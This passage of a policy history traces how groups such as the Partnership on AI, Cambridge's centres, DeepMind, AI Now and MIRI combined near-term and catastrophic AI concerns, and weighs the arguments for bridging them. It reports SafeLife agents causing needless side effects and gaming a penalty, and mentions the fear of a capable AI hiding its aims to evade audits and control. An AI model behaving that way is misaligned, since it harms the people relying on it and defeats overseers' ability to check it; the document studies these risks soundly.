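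The Partnership on AI kept the two halves of its board equal, so the companies had no majority of their own. *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* reports that Apple and Facebook each replaced their representative and that each founding company kept its seat. This gave the companies a permanent place in every decision about strategy.

They had also written the founding text, the eight tenets listed in Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, before any outsider joined the board. Members promised to protect privacy, make AI understandable to people, and oppose uses that would violate human rights or international conventions. On safety, they promised that AI would be robust and reliable and would operate "within secure constraints". Horvitz told Xconomy that during the drafting he could sense lawyers at some of the other companies weighing what the words would mean for business, but he didn't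 think anybody felt the final wording was a compromise.

### Containment in the goals, hospitals in the programme

In its launch press release, which Hager (2016) quoted in *World's Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI*, the Partnership on AI promised research on fairness, privacy and the "reliability and robustness of the technology", but did not mention safety. By April 2017, its goals covered fairness and inclusivity, security and privacy, and "containment, safety, and robustness" (Partnership on AI, 2017). In AI safety research, containment usually means keeping a powerful system in a closed environment where it cannot affect the outside world. The Partnership did not define the word, so an engineer could equally take it to mean limiting the damage from an ordinary fault.

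The Partnership's goals were broad, and it divided its work into "thematic pillars". Partnership on AI's *About Us* describes six: safety-critical AI; fair, transparent and accountable AI; labour and the economy; collaboration between people and AI; influences on society; and AI for social good. Catastrophic risk would fit most naturally under the first, but that pillar's description is about healthcare and transport, where careful use of AI might prevent "thousands of needless deaths". The Partnership undertook to study the use of AI "in safety-critical application areas". "Safety-critical" is a long-standing engineering term for settings such as hospitals and cockpits, where a fault can kill.

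Two phrases in the pillars would still have sounded familiar to AI safety researchers. One was that systems should be "aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people they affect. The other, under collaboration, was that AI systems should work with people "to resolve uncertainties about human goals". This is close to an approach Stuart Russell was then developing for much more capable machines. The wording permitted work on advanced AI but did not require it.

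Nick Bostrom endorsed the Partnership at its launch. He expected AI to transform society "over the coming years and decades" and found it encouraging that industry was creating a forum to share best practices and discuss responsible innovation. He did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Oren Etzioni, who disputed Bostrom's warnings that same year, endorsed the Partnership on the same page. Bostrom's support is good evidence that he thought the forum was worth having, but only weak evidence that he expected it to work on the risks he studied.

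The Partnership then recruited from both communities. Its new partners in May 2017 included Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as well as the New York research institute Data & Society, Human Rights Watch and the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. By January 2020 it had more than a hundred partners, including AI Now and the Future of Life Institute. Access Now, another digital-rights group that was a partner at the time, resigned later that year.

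### The working groups, and who had the last word

Partners did much of the early work in groups. The first three, on labour, fairness and safety, began in 2018 and soon involved more than 150 people. According to Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters*, each had two co-chairs, one from a company and one from a university or civil society group:

| Group | Company co-chair | Other co-chair |
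|---|---|---|
| AI, labour and the economy | Michael Chui, McKinsey | Elonnai Hickok, Centre for Internet and Society |
| Safety-critical AI | Ashish Kapoor, Microsoft | Peter Eckersley, Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| Fair, transparent and accountable AI | Verity Harding, DeepMind | Edward Felten, Princeton |

The safety group met last, on 24 May 2018, at Microsoft's offices in San Francisco. Its charter, Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI*, includes both time horizons. The "urgent short-term question" was how to make systems behave safely in fields such as medicine, transport and computer security. The "pressing longer-term question" was what social and technical foundations people would need as the technology grew more capable. The charter does not mention AGI or extinction. Its proposed topics include attacks on machine-learning systems already in use and ways to measure how safe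 and predictable a system is.

Members could read the longer-term question as an invitation to work on AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), attended a Partnership meeting and helped the safety group draft several proposals on "AI/AGI safety" and strategy, according to CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019). So at least some participants wanted to do this work. The vague charter allowed them to take part without requiring members focused on hospitals and transport to agree with them, but it did not commit the group to spending time on AGI.

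The groups worked by discussion. Partnership on AI's *Agenda PAI FTA*, the programme for a meeting of the fairness group, set aside 45 minutes for members to comment on a draft charter and "align on a final" version. The co-chairs' draft project plan came next, followed by small-group sessions to revise it. This is a sensible way to get 150 busy people started, but it favours projects that nobody in the room strongly opposes. Those projects were more likely to concern a known fault in a product than a disputed forecast about superintelligence.

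When discussion did not produce agreement, staff could decide. Partnership on AI described itself as independent in its *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020) and the accompanying annual report, and wrote that partners would contribute to its decisions "but never individually dictate" them. Staff had drafted its 2019 report on criminal justice this way, using suggestions or text from several dozen partner organisations, and warned readers not to take it as the view of any one of them. A partner that disagreed could therefore stay a member without having to defend the report, and no single company could veto publication.

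### What the Partnership produced

The Partnership lived on dues from its company members and on grants, and by 2019 it employed researchers of its own. These were its main products on the two sets of harms:

| Date | Product | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Report on risk-assessment tools in American courts | Unfair detention and sentencing |
| 2019 | Case studies of companies introducing AI at work | Effects on jobs and workers |
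| December 2019 | SafeLife, a test for learning systems | Unwanted side effects |
| February 2020 | Guide to how facial recognition works | Misidentification and surveillance |
| April 2020 | Brief against using PATTERN, a prison risk score, for pandemic transfers | Racial disparity |
| June 2020 | Twelve principles for labelling manipulated media | Deception online |
| November 2020 | AI Incident Database | Failures of every kind that had caused or nearly caused harm |
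| 2021 | White paper on publishing risky research | Misuse, now and later |

The courts report dealt with the kind of software that ProPublica had investigated in 2016. The Partnership judged the tools immature and listed minimum requirements for states to meet before they went on using them. A year later it objected more bluntly to PATTERN, a program that predicts rearrest. In March 2020 the US attorney general, William Barr, had asked prison officials to consider PATTERN scores, among other factors, when choosing which federal prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Prisoners who scored above "minimum" were not to have priority. The Partnership's brief argued that PATTERN should not guide these decisions at all. Its review of 2020 reported that an earlier version of the program had given the minimum score to 7 per cent of African American men and 30 per cent of white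 men. This is some evidence that a body founded by technology companies could give more than bland advice, though none of the founders sold PATTERN, so they had little to lose from the criticism.

SafeLife came closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. *Introducing SafeLife* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) starts with the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Its owner wants the coffee quickly, but without the robot stepping on the cat, robbing the grocer or crashing the stock market, and nobody can list everything a robot should not do. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore asked whether a system can learn to leave alone whatever its task does not require it to change.

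To test this, they used a grid of cells that live, die and form patterns under the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A learning program, or agent, moves around the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. It is supposed to leave green patterns undisturbed, but agents trained only on points disrupted them. One learned to clear red cells by disrupting everything on the board, because that was easiest.

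Wainwright and Eckersley then added a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On boards where nothing moved unless the agent moved it, the agent that removed patterns cleared most of the red cells and spared the green ones, but took much longer. The agent that built patterns became so cautious that it wandered about and never finished. On boards that changed by themselves, the penalty backfired because it also counted natural changes against the agent. One agent rushed to destroy the cells that were producing new patterns, to keep the board still. In mazes, even a slight penalty stopped agents from finding the exit and made them barely safer.

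The experiment made a vague worry measurable and showed that an obvious remedy fails. It also served both sets of concerns, because a household robot needs this kind of restraint today and a much more capable system would need it more. In *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, Wainwright (2020) wrote that the problem had "both short and long-term implications". But SafeLife deals with badly specified tasks, the one area where the two sets already overlapped in the 2015 research agenda, and it has no counterpart for discrimination or lost work.

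The incident database combined harms differently, by collecting them in one file. It opened with more than a thousand reports, and a search for "policing" returned dozens of them. Incident 72 concerned a man who wrote "good morning" on social media and was reportedly arrested after software translated it as "attack them". The database was modelled on the accident records that aviation regulators have long kept so that others can learn from them. The Partnership on AI later listed it under safety in *Safety Critical AI*, although it was also meant for failures of fairness, because the Partnership was by then using "safety" broadly. Since the database records past incidents, it offers little help with a catastrophe that has never happened.

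Work on publication norms was more forward-looking, because researchers were asked to consider, before releasing a result, how others might misuse it. The Partnership helped run a workshop on the oversight of new AI research in December 2020, but its white paper with six recommendations did not come out until 2021, according to Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*.

The same staff at PAI Labs, the in-house unit, did both kinds of work. In a single year they studied definitions of fairness, explanations of machine learning and safe learning systems. From September 2018 the unit had a single director of research, Eckersley, who had co-chaired the safety group and went on to co-write SafeLife. In so small a unit, the interests of one or two people could determine how much safety research was done.

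### Cambridge's two centres

At Cambridge, a group working on catastrophic risk founded a second centre to study AI more broadly. The group, CSER, studied threats that could end civilisation or the human species, including AI, engineered pandemics and environmental collapse. It developed the proposal for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which won a £10 million grant in December 2015 and opened in October 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, wrote that safe and beneficial AI would be central to CFI, but that CFI would have "a broader remit" than CSER, whose AI work concentrated on catastrophe and superintelligence. He gave autonomous weapons as an example of the near-term problems CFI would study.

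The founders' interests shaped the early programme of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Bostrom led the Oxford branch and Russell led the Berkeley one. Business Insider picked out six projects from the new centre's website, none of them about bias. Their subjects included the value alignment problem (how to give machines goals that match human values), autonomous weapons and responsible innovation. The agenda then broadened. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price, the centre's academic director, described ten projects, which ranged from aligning AI with human values to fair and interpretable machine learning and the effects of AI on democracy. The centre later grouped its work into programmes, with long-term safety under "Futures and responsibility" and fairness under "Trust and society".

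Each of the ten projects had its own academic leader, and most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. Because the projects were separate, few disagreements about priorities needed settling once the money was in place. Someone who thought superintelligence a distraction could run a project on democracy and leave the alignment project to others. The drawback was that nobody had to weigh the two concerns against each other. A ten-year grant could support this separation, while the Partnership's yearly round of dues and projects could not.

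The two centres had different remits but shared people. Ó hÉigeartaigh spent much of 2016 and 2017 getting CFI running while still in charge of CSER. Jess Whittlestone, who later criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term" with Carina Prunkl, was a postdoctoral researcher at CFI and also worked on a project for CSER. She was lead author of a 2019 research roadmap on the ethics of algorithms, data and AI. The centres' joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), also had a mixed staff. Its *Research themes* describes Alexa Hagerty's research on how people view emotion-recognition software. Ó hÉigeartaigh and two colleagues helped to write a report on how outsiders could verify AI developers' claims.

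CSER discussed both sets of harms when it dealt with industry. CSER's *Partnership on AI* (2016), which welcomed the new partnership, put biased algorithms and job losses first and the safe development of more powerful AI second. But in January 2020 the Partnership listed CFI, the centre with the wider remit, among its members and not CSER, although CSER's director had helped to write proposals for the safety group.

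### Oxford and DeepMind

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a narrower focus. Its four research areas in 2017 were the long-run prospects of humanity, the technical safety of AI, AI strategy, and dangerous pathogens. The institute's *FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) described AI strategy as the study of how geopolitics and governance would affect the development of "advanced artificial intelligence". The Centre for the Governance of AI grew out of this area, and Allan Dafoe directed it from 2018.

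Dafoe set the agenda himself in a long research plan published that year. The risks he listed included lost jobs and inequality, as well as totalitarian government and a race between states that neglected safety. But he chose topics for their bearing on advanced AI and extreme risks. He included everyday harms where they might contribute to something larger, for example if mass unemployment destabilised a country. His staff broadly agreed with this approach, so they had less to negotiate than the members of the Partnership did.

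The group covered a broader range of harms when it asked other people for their views. In a survey that Dafoe and Baobao Zhang published in 2019, two thousand American adults rated thirteen problems that AI might cause. The list included biased hiring software, surveillance and loss of privacy, as well as AI systems whose goals conflict with human values. This was a useful way to combine both sets of harms, and it took little effort, because a research group can ask the public about both in one questionnaire without deciding how to divide its own time between them.

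DeepMind divided the work between teams. In October 2017 it set up a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, under Verity Harding and Sean Legassick. Most of the unit's six themes concerned present-day problems such as privacy, fairness and economic inequality, but one covered misuse and unintended consequences, and another AI's morality and values. A separate safety team did the technical work on keeping advanced systems under control. In late 2017 it published a set of small grid worlds for testing problems such as side effects. SafeLife was an attempt to go beyond such simple tests.

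DeepMind covered both sets of harms, but with separate teams. The ethics unit had outside fellows, including Bostrom, the economist Diane Coyle and Edward Felten, who could advise but not instruct. Both teams answered to the company's leadership, which would have settled any dispute over priorities out of public view. Felten and Harding also chaired the Partnership's fairness group, he as the academic and she as the company representative. He was a fellow of the unit she led at the time, which makes the Partnership's balance between academics and companies look a little weaker.

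### AI Now and MIRI

Unlike these groups, the AI Now Institute at New York University left superintelligence out of its programme. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google launched it in November 2017, after the 2016 symposium and report, whose subtitle limited them to AI "in the near-term". The institute studied rights and liberties, labour and automation, bias and inclusion, and "safety and critical infrastructure". Much like the Partnership's safety pillar, this last area covered AI in hospitals, power grids and other systems that people already depended on.

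AI Now's founders and researchers set its agenda and signed its reports without needing the consent of a hundred partners, and this showed in their recommendations. In 2017 they called on public agencies responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Two years later, the Partnership took a partly similar position on court software, but with conditions. Part of the delay was due to the time it takes to start a large organisation. AI Now also joined the Partnership, so it belonged to a body that combined the two sets of harms even though it refused to combine them in its own research.

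MIRI was just as selective in the other direction. Its researchers worked on mathematical questions about how a highly capable machine could reason reliably and pursue the goals its designers intended, and they did not study courts, hiring or privacy. In 2016 they disagreed about method. Some wanted to start from the machine-learning techniques then in use, and others from more abstract theory, so MIRI adopted a second research agenda and divided its researchers between the two. CFI's separate projects were a similar solution, but MIRI's disagreement was far smaller, since everyone involved already accepted that advanced AI was the problem.

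In November 2018 MIRI went further, announcing that it would keep most new research private by default, partly out of concern that some results might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. A small institute whose staff shared one fear could do this, but the Partnership could hardly have done the same, since it existed to spread best practice among competing companies and many of its members worked to get AI developers to disclose more.

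## Why combine them, and do the arguments for it hold?

The main arguments for combining catastrophic and everyday harms appeared in papers published between 2018 and 2021, after the Partnership on AI and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre had put both on their agendas. Those papers are therefore more useful for judging whether the combination made sense than for explaining why the founders chose it.

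### Stated reasons and suspected motives

In public, advocates argued that the two communities wanted much the same thing and wasted effort on quarrelling, that today's problems affect later ones, and that policy-makers would take a united field more seriously. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute behind the Asilomar principles, also saw little conflict between the two. She thought they hardly competed for staff or money, because people who care most about social justice tend to work on algorithmic bias, while those who care most about the long-term future tend to work on superintelligence (Future of Life Institute, 2018).

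Some observers have suspected that people worried about extinction took up everyday harms so that others would listen to them. The best evidence for this comes from Baum, an advocate of combining the two. He advised stressing near-term AI because its importance was "relatively easy to sell" to AI researchers, and he expected some of the people persuaded to take up long-term problems later. He didn't hide this strategy, since he published it in a journal, but it shows that he valued attention to everyday harms partly as a way to get people to work on catastrophic ones.

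The advocates' employers are consistent with the same suspicion. Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the other early advocates included the heads of both Cambridge centres and a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Few came from fairness research. A more innocent explanation is that many AI researchers at the time thought talk of superintelligence would damage their respectability, so the people who studied it had more to gain from a truce.

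Critics have also suspected companies of using talk of AI risk to protect their reputations and avoid regulation. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the charges that talk of existential risk makes a company's products look powerful, attracts staff and investors, and draws regulators away from copyright and surveillance. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who called a much-publicised statement on extinction risk "openly regulatory interference". This is evidence of who benefits, but not of what anyone intended, and most of it concerns the public warnings of 2023 rather than the combined agendas of 2016 to 2020. The Information Technology Industry Council's 2017 statement is better evidence for the earlier period, because it combined promises on bias and human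 control with a request that governments be cautious about new laws.

### Common ground between the factions

Baum thought the dispute followed the wrong dividing line, and he began by showing that people within each faction had different motives. Some "futurists" wanted to build machines with general intelligence. Others reasoned from equality. If all lives count equally, then future lives count too, and there could be far more of them than there are people alive now, so even a small chance that AI kills everyone outweighs most present problems. Baum found it ironic that the principle behind opposition to racial bias could lead people to neglect racial bias. Some "presentists" wanted to reduce harms that were already happening, while others disliked speculation or thought the social effects of AI were someone else's job.

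He proposed a new line between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. Societalists from both of the old factions could then gain from the same work:

- Norms: if more AI researchers care about the social effects of their work, both causes have more helpers. Baum expected the habit to last, so that these researchers would turn to advanced AI as it came closer.
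- Technical research: some problems arise in weak and powerful systems alike. His example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others on preventing unintended harm, which people in both factions had praised.
- Policy: work on today's AI gives lawyers and officials technical knowledge that they will need later, and it can create lasting institutions.

Baum deliberately picked activities that "require no compromise or other sacrifice". His case for joint projects of this kind is convincing, but it does not justify a shared budget. He accepted that societalists would still disagree about which effects of AI matter most and regarded this as normal politics.

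His policy argument is the weakest of the three. He suggested keeping rules from going out of date with general wording such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". That rule would survive any change in technology, but only because it is so vague. Northpointe could have said COMPAS complied with it, while the defendants whose risk COMPAS overstated could have said it didn't.

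### Links between present and later harms

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who ran the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made a stronger claim than Baum's in their two-page comment *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that each community had good reasons to take the other's work seriously. Current research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so people worried about those outcomes should study present issues. People working on present issues could use the other group's forecasts and contingency planning.

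One of their examples was explainability. If regulators require that people be able to understand an AI system's decisions, more money will go into transparent systems, and developers may neglect methods that are powerful but opaque. This is plausible, but it depends on regulators being able to define explainability for a system whose decisions rest on many correlations. If they defined it poorly, developers would produce paperwork without changing their research.

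The argument also depends on what counts as long-term. According to a Bowdoin College summary, the article listed both wide-scale job loss and superintelligence as long-term concerns. Present policy is easy to connect with future unemployment, but connecting it with loss of control over AI takes several more steps.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) tried to supply some of them. It argues that AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without becoming superintelligent, because the harms it already does to society and politics could make other existential risks worse. The Trust & Technology Initiative gave a possible example: if advanced language models routinely ran fake online personas, they could corrupt the information democracies rely on. A society in that condition would presumably handle a pandemic or an arms race worse.

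The 2022 paper describes itself as only a first step and calls for estimates of how likely the various paths are. Without them, the argument shows that present harms could raise existential risk but not by how much, and a small contribution is a poor reason to work on bias rather than on something that reduces existential risk more directly. Opponents of discrimination also can't rely on support won by this argument, since someone who fights bias only because it might contribute to extinction should stop if the link turns out to be weak.

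### What the disagreement is really about

Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted to clarify the debate more than to reconcile its two sides. They found that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" combined four separate questions, and they thought that two of these, about certainty and extremity, were really about people's motives. Because the most extreme harms tend to be speculative and the best-understood problems less extreme, researchers often have to favour one kind over the other. They suspected that this tension was a central cause of the divide.

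They also looked for the underlying beliefs. Some are moral, such as whether people alive today have a special claim on us, or whether the worst off should come first. Others are factual, such as how fast AI will improve and whether anyone can usefully prepare for it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that nobody could work on the problem productively yet, so moral arguments about future generations would not have addressed his objection.

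Their positive case for a wider agenda used a chart of AI capabilities against the timing of impacts. They placed the AI Now Institute in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI mostly studied long-term effects, from systems at every level of capability, and the Leverhulme Centre covered a much wider area than either. Both authors worked mainly on the longer-term effects of current and somewhat more advanced systems, which they thought others had neglected, such as how today's data-intensive systems might gradually change what people expect of privacy. Dividing research into only two camps can easily leave such questions out.

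The Trust & Technology Initiative reached a similar conclusion from the "Collingridge dilemma", in which people cannot predict a technology's effects while it is new, and by the time the effects are visible it is often too late to change them. It recommended studying the next 5 to 15 years, which are close enough to forecast from current trends but far enough away to influence.

Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to say whether they mean capabilities or impacts, to state their assumptions, and to find out why others have different priorities. Two people who do this may find that they will never agree, for example because one of them gives priority to the people who are worst off, whatever the probabilities. Prunkl and Whittlestone would not count that as a failure, since they wanted debate about such questions. But it means their paper supports honest bargaining between the communities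 more than it supports a merger.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, accepted that some of the disagreement might be permanent. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on a practical measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. This suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. The best-known precedent they cite is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters did not have to agree on where rights come from.

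Stix knew the practical side of the problem, since she coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI while writing the paper. She and Maas feared that policy-makers would treat a divided field as a set of interest groups, and that people with narrower aims would organise faster. They offered three historical cases:

- Nanotechnology: a public quarrel in 2003 between the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley hardened into a caricature of the field, and researchers arguably missed a chance to promote its responsible development.
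- Genetic engineering: the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 discussed the risks openly, which arguably led to better-informed public and political debate.
- Missile defence: technical and social scientists united against anti-ballistic missiles, persuaded officials, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them.

Three chosen cases cannot establish a rule. The two successes also involved a specific demand, which most of the AI principles lacked. The scientists who opposed missile defence did not have to divide their efforts between two kinds of harm.

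Stix and Maas proposed four areas for agreement on AI: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of citizens from hidden manipulation. The last illustrates their method, because people can support the same restrictions on surveillance for different reasons. One supporter might object to companies that profit from watching and steering people, while another might fear that a future government could use the same tools to make its values permanent.

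They acknowledged that such an agreement is brittle, because nobody has worked out in advance how far it extends. It is also a stopgap, and it may end discussion before people find a better policy. They admitted assuming that AI policy is urgent, which others might dispute. Their worst case was an agreement on vague values such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which would hide the disagreement without producing a policy.

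That worst case describes many of the ethics principles of 2016 to 2019. An incompletely theorized agreement specifies what to do but not why. The Asilomar principle on catastrophic risk does nearly the reverse, giving a reason to act but little detail about what to do.

### One audit rule, two fears

Sætra and Danaher mention algorithm audits as something both communities might support. Suppose a government proposes that companies must have an independent auditor examine an AI system before they release it. Ana supports the rule because she fears discrimination, and Ben because he fears that people will lose control of AI.

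Ana and Ben can agree on a good deal without either having to persuade the other. Both want auditors to have access to the working system, not just the company's description of it. Both want written records of how the company trained and tested it, although Ana will look for groups missing from the data and Ben for signs of dangerous abilities. They also both want auditors the company cannot fire for an unwelcome report.

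They start to disagree when officials write the details:

| Question | Ana, who fears discrimination | Ben, who fears loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Any that affect people's jobs, loans or liberty, however simple | The most capable general systems, whatever their use |
| What threshold? | How much the decision matters to the person | How much the system can do |
| What is a failure? | Unequal errors between groups | Any serious sign that the system evades control |
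| When? | Before release and regularly afterwards | Before release and during training |
| What follows? | Correction, withdrawal or compensation | A halt to training or release |

Ana would put a simple scoring program such as COMPAS near the top of her list, while Ben would leave it off his. Ben would want to examine a powerful model that a company used only in its own laboratory, but a rule about release would not cover it. The timing of such a rule would also suit neither of them, because some discrimination appears only once a system is used on real applicants, and a dangerous system might do damage before anyone releases it.

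Their tests differ too. Ana can set a tolerance. If she allowed a gap of five percentage points between groups in the share of people wrongly labelled high-risk, COMPAS would have failed, since ProPublica found a gap of about 21 points. (The dispute over COMPAS shows that people who worry about discrimination still have to agree on a measure.)

Ben's problem is that the failures he is looking for are rare. If an auditor runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures, the usual statistical bound still allows a true failure rate of about 3 in 1,000. For a system used a million times a day, that could mean 3,000 failures daily, which might be tolerable for minor errors but not for attempts to escape human control. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes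 the fear that a capable AI would hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. If it did, more tests of the same kind would not help much.

The regulator also has a limited budget. Suppose it has 100 months of auditors' time a year, and a hiring program takes two months to audit while a very advanced model takes twenty. It can audit fifty hiring programs, five advanced models, or some mixture, and the agreement between Ana and Ben gives it no way to choose.

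A sensible law would keep the shared rules on access, records and independence but give the two kinds of audit separate tests and budgets. This is narrower than the original proposal, but it would still work if the two sides disagreed. It also fits Stix and Maas's advice to tie such agreements to concrete measures.

### Remedies, budgets and company interests

The audit example shows a wider weakness in arguments from common ground. Bristow and colleagues note that both communities want to address root causes such as competitive pressure and companies' limited accountability. But problems with the same cause may need different remedies. A pause in training the most powerful models would slow competition between their developers, but employers could still use biased hiring programs. Banning risk scores from courtrooms would help defendants without reducing that competition.

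Remedies can even conflict. Publishing the details of a system helps outsiders look for bias, but it may also help people misuse the system. Stix and Maas list publication norms as an area of agreement. Both communities may well want researchers to think before they publish, but they could still disagree about what to publish.

The main advocates can fairly reply that they never proposed a full merger. Stix and Maas expected some projects to interest only one community and thought this variety was healthy. The objection therefore counts less against their paper than against organisations that put both sets of harms into one programme and assumed the same work would reduce both.

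Krakovna's claim that the fields hardly compete does not solve the budget problem either. It may have been true of the field as a whole if each side attracted different donors and researchers, but a single organisation has limited money and staff in a given year. She recognised that the two sets of concerns could compete for media attention, and suggested resolving this, at least in theory, by giving current problems essentially all the airtime. That would end the competition only by removing the other set from public view.

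Häggström argues more generally that attention to one field may reduce attention to the other if the total is fixed, or may increase interest in AI's effects as a whole and benefit both. The two preliminary studies he cites suggest the second, but neither is conclusive. Even if he is right about public attention, a research director still has to choose between the two fields when hiring.

Bristow and colleagues suggest making different teams responsible for different concerns, as DeepMind did, but somebody still has to set the teams' budgets. Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend that groups state their priorities and assumptions. This is probably more useful here, because a partner that knows an organisation cares most about extreme risks can decide whether to join on those terms.

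A vague consensus may also suit companies, which can look responsible without changing anything. Sætra and Danaher report that some people see the industry's extinction warnings as an attempt to suggest that companies can regulate themselves. A promise of "beneficial" AI that covers every harm and sets no test can be read the same way. But vagueness is weak evidence that companies planned it, because Asilomar's 90 per cent threshold would have favoured broad wording even if no company had attended.

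### Can one scale measure both harms?

Sætra and Danaher drew on ordinary risk management, where an organisation lists its risks and ranks them by likelihood and impact. Their tentative chart rated runaway AI as unlikely but enormous in impact, and bias as extremely likely but with less impact than extinction. They compared this to a chemical company that worries about both spills this year and its long-term survival. Competent managers would plan for both in proportion to each risk. These managers could also decide to tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

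Taking extinction seriously does not require ignoring other harms. A company could acknowledge the risk and tolerate it for now. But the method needs probabilities, and the two communities disagree about those more than about almost anything else. The Asilomar principle on catastrophic risk has the same problem.

Some critics would reject the chart itself, because they think that choosing which risks to discuss is a use of power and that listing extinction gives its advocates influence they have not earned. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Sætra and Danaher doubted that such critics would fill in a risk matrix, and saw only a slim chance of a tactical truce on matters such as audits and military AI. They still argued that separating the size of a risk from the politics of talking about it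 would help. That is good advice for people already willing to negotiate, but it is unlikely to persuade those who think the other side is acting in bad faith.

### Shorter timelines and newer arguments

Häggström, who describes himself as closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, added a reason that was only partly available when the earlier papers were written. In 2020, the most ambitious forecast still put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. He therefore wanted to drop the label "long-term" and thought advocates should rely less on the interests of distant generations, since people alive today were in danger.

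Shorter timelines remove much of the moral disagreement that Baum described, because someone who cares only about people alive today has a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe that might kill them within the decade. The factual disagreement remains, since an earlier date will not persuade someone who thinks such a catastrophe is impossible. Shorter timelines may also make cooperation harder, because people who expect disaster soon have less patience for a shared agenda that moves slowly.

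Häggström also proposed an alliance against "accelerationists", who regard regulation and excessive caution as the main threat to a good future with AI. A common opponent can hold a coalition together while it defends a bill, but helps much less in deciding what the bill should contain. Some critics reject the alliance altogether. The writer Émile Torres argues that AI safety and accelerationism grew from the same movements, and that safety advocates will join the race to superintelligence once they believe they can control it. Häggström calls for unity anyway, but concedes that the leaders of the main AI companies have endorsed safety while racing ahead.

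The most recent version of the argument is more technical. Roytburg and Miller match transparency, a concern of AI ethics, with interpretability, the safety community's attempt to understand what happens inside a model. They also match accountability with "scalable oversight", ways for people to supervise systems too complex to check directly. Researchers could test these overlaps by building a tool and seeing whether it serves both purposes. The purposes differ, though, because a rejected job applicant needs a reason she can challenge, while a safety researcher may be looking for a hidden goal in the system.

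Their evidence for a common political outlook is weaker. They cite the founding of new laboratories, including the Distributed AI Research Institute, and broad support for the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training powerful models. But Timnit Gebru, who founded the institute, criticized the letter.

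## How much attention did catastrophic risk get inside the combined agendas?

Catastrophic risk had its own principle or chapter in a few well-known texts, but little or no space in most others. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups of researchers compared the topics in dozens of AI ethics documents and broadly agreed that fairness, privacy and transparency were among the most common. Their results are less reliable for catastrophic risk, because the researchers behind one widely read review missed it in texts where it was plainly present, and other reviews had no category for it. More recent studies of research papers found that specialists in AI ethics and AI safety seldom discussed each other's positions.

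### Scores for 112 documents

The most detailed count comes from Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*. They collected 112 documents in English or English translation, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies had issued 54 of them, companies 26, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 32. The NGOs included universities and professional associations. Schiff and his colleagues scored every document on 25 topics, one of which was AGI and existential threats:

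- 0: the topic is absent.
- 1: the document mentions the topic in passing or leaves it undeveloped.
- 2: the topic has a section or principle of its own, or the document gives at least two of the following: a definition, a reason why the topic matters, and a recommendation.

Short documents could score well, since one clear sentence in a one-page code was enough for a 2. Two people scored each document separately, then compared their results in discussions that totaled more than 40 hours. They gave credit for a topic only when the relevant keywords appeared or the meaning was unambiguous.

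Social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability had the highest average scores. AGI and existential threats were among the six topics with the least attention, along with cultural sensitivity, psychological effects, misinformation, relationships between people, and relationships between people and robots. In their summary of the study, Schiff and colleagues gave existential risk as an example of a concern that all three sectors neglected.

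Most of the documents that did raise AGI or existential threats described them as uncertain or unrealistic, and therefore not a current priority. Schiff and colleagues cite two examples, a 2016 White House report and a 2018 paper from an Austrian government council. The scores measure how fully a document covers a topic, not what it concludes, so a section explaining why nobody need worry about superintelligence would get the same 2 as a section demanding urgent safety research. Even the low average therefore probably overstates support for working on the problem.

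But the average covers AI ethics documents in general, many of which were never meant to combine the two sets of harms. A ministry's strategy for economic growth lowers the score for AGI, but it is not evidence of how the Asilomar organisers or the Partnership on AI treated the subject. The sample also leaves out ordinary academic research, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appeared.

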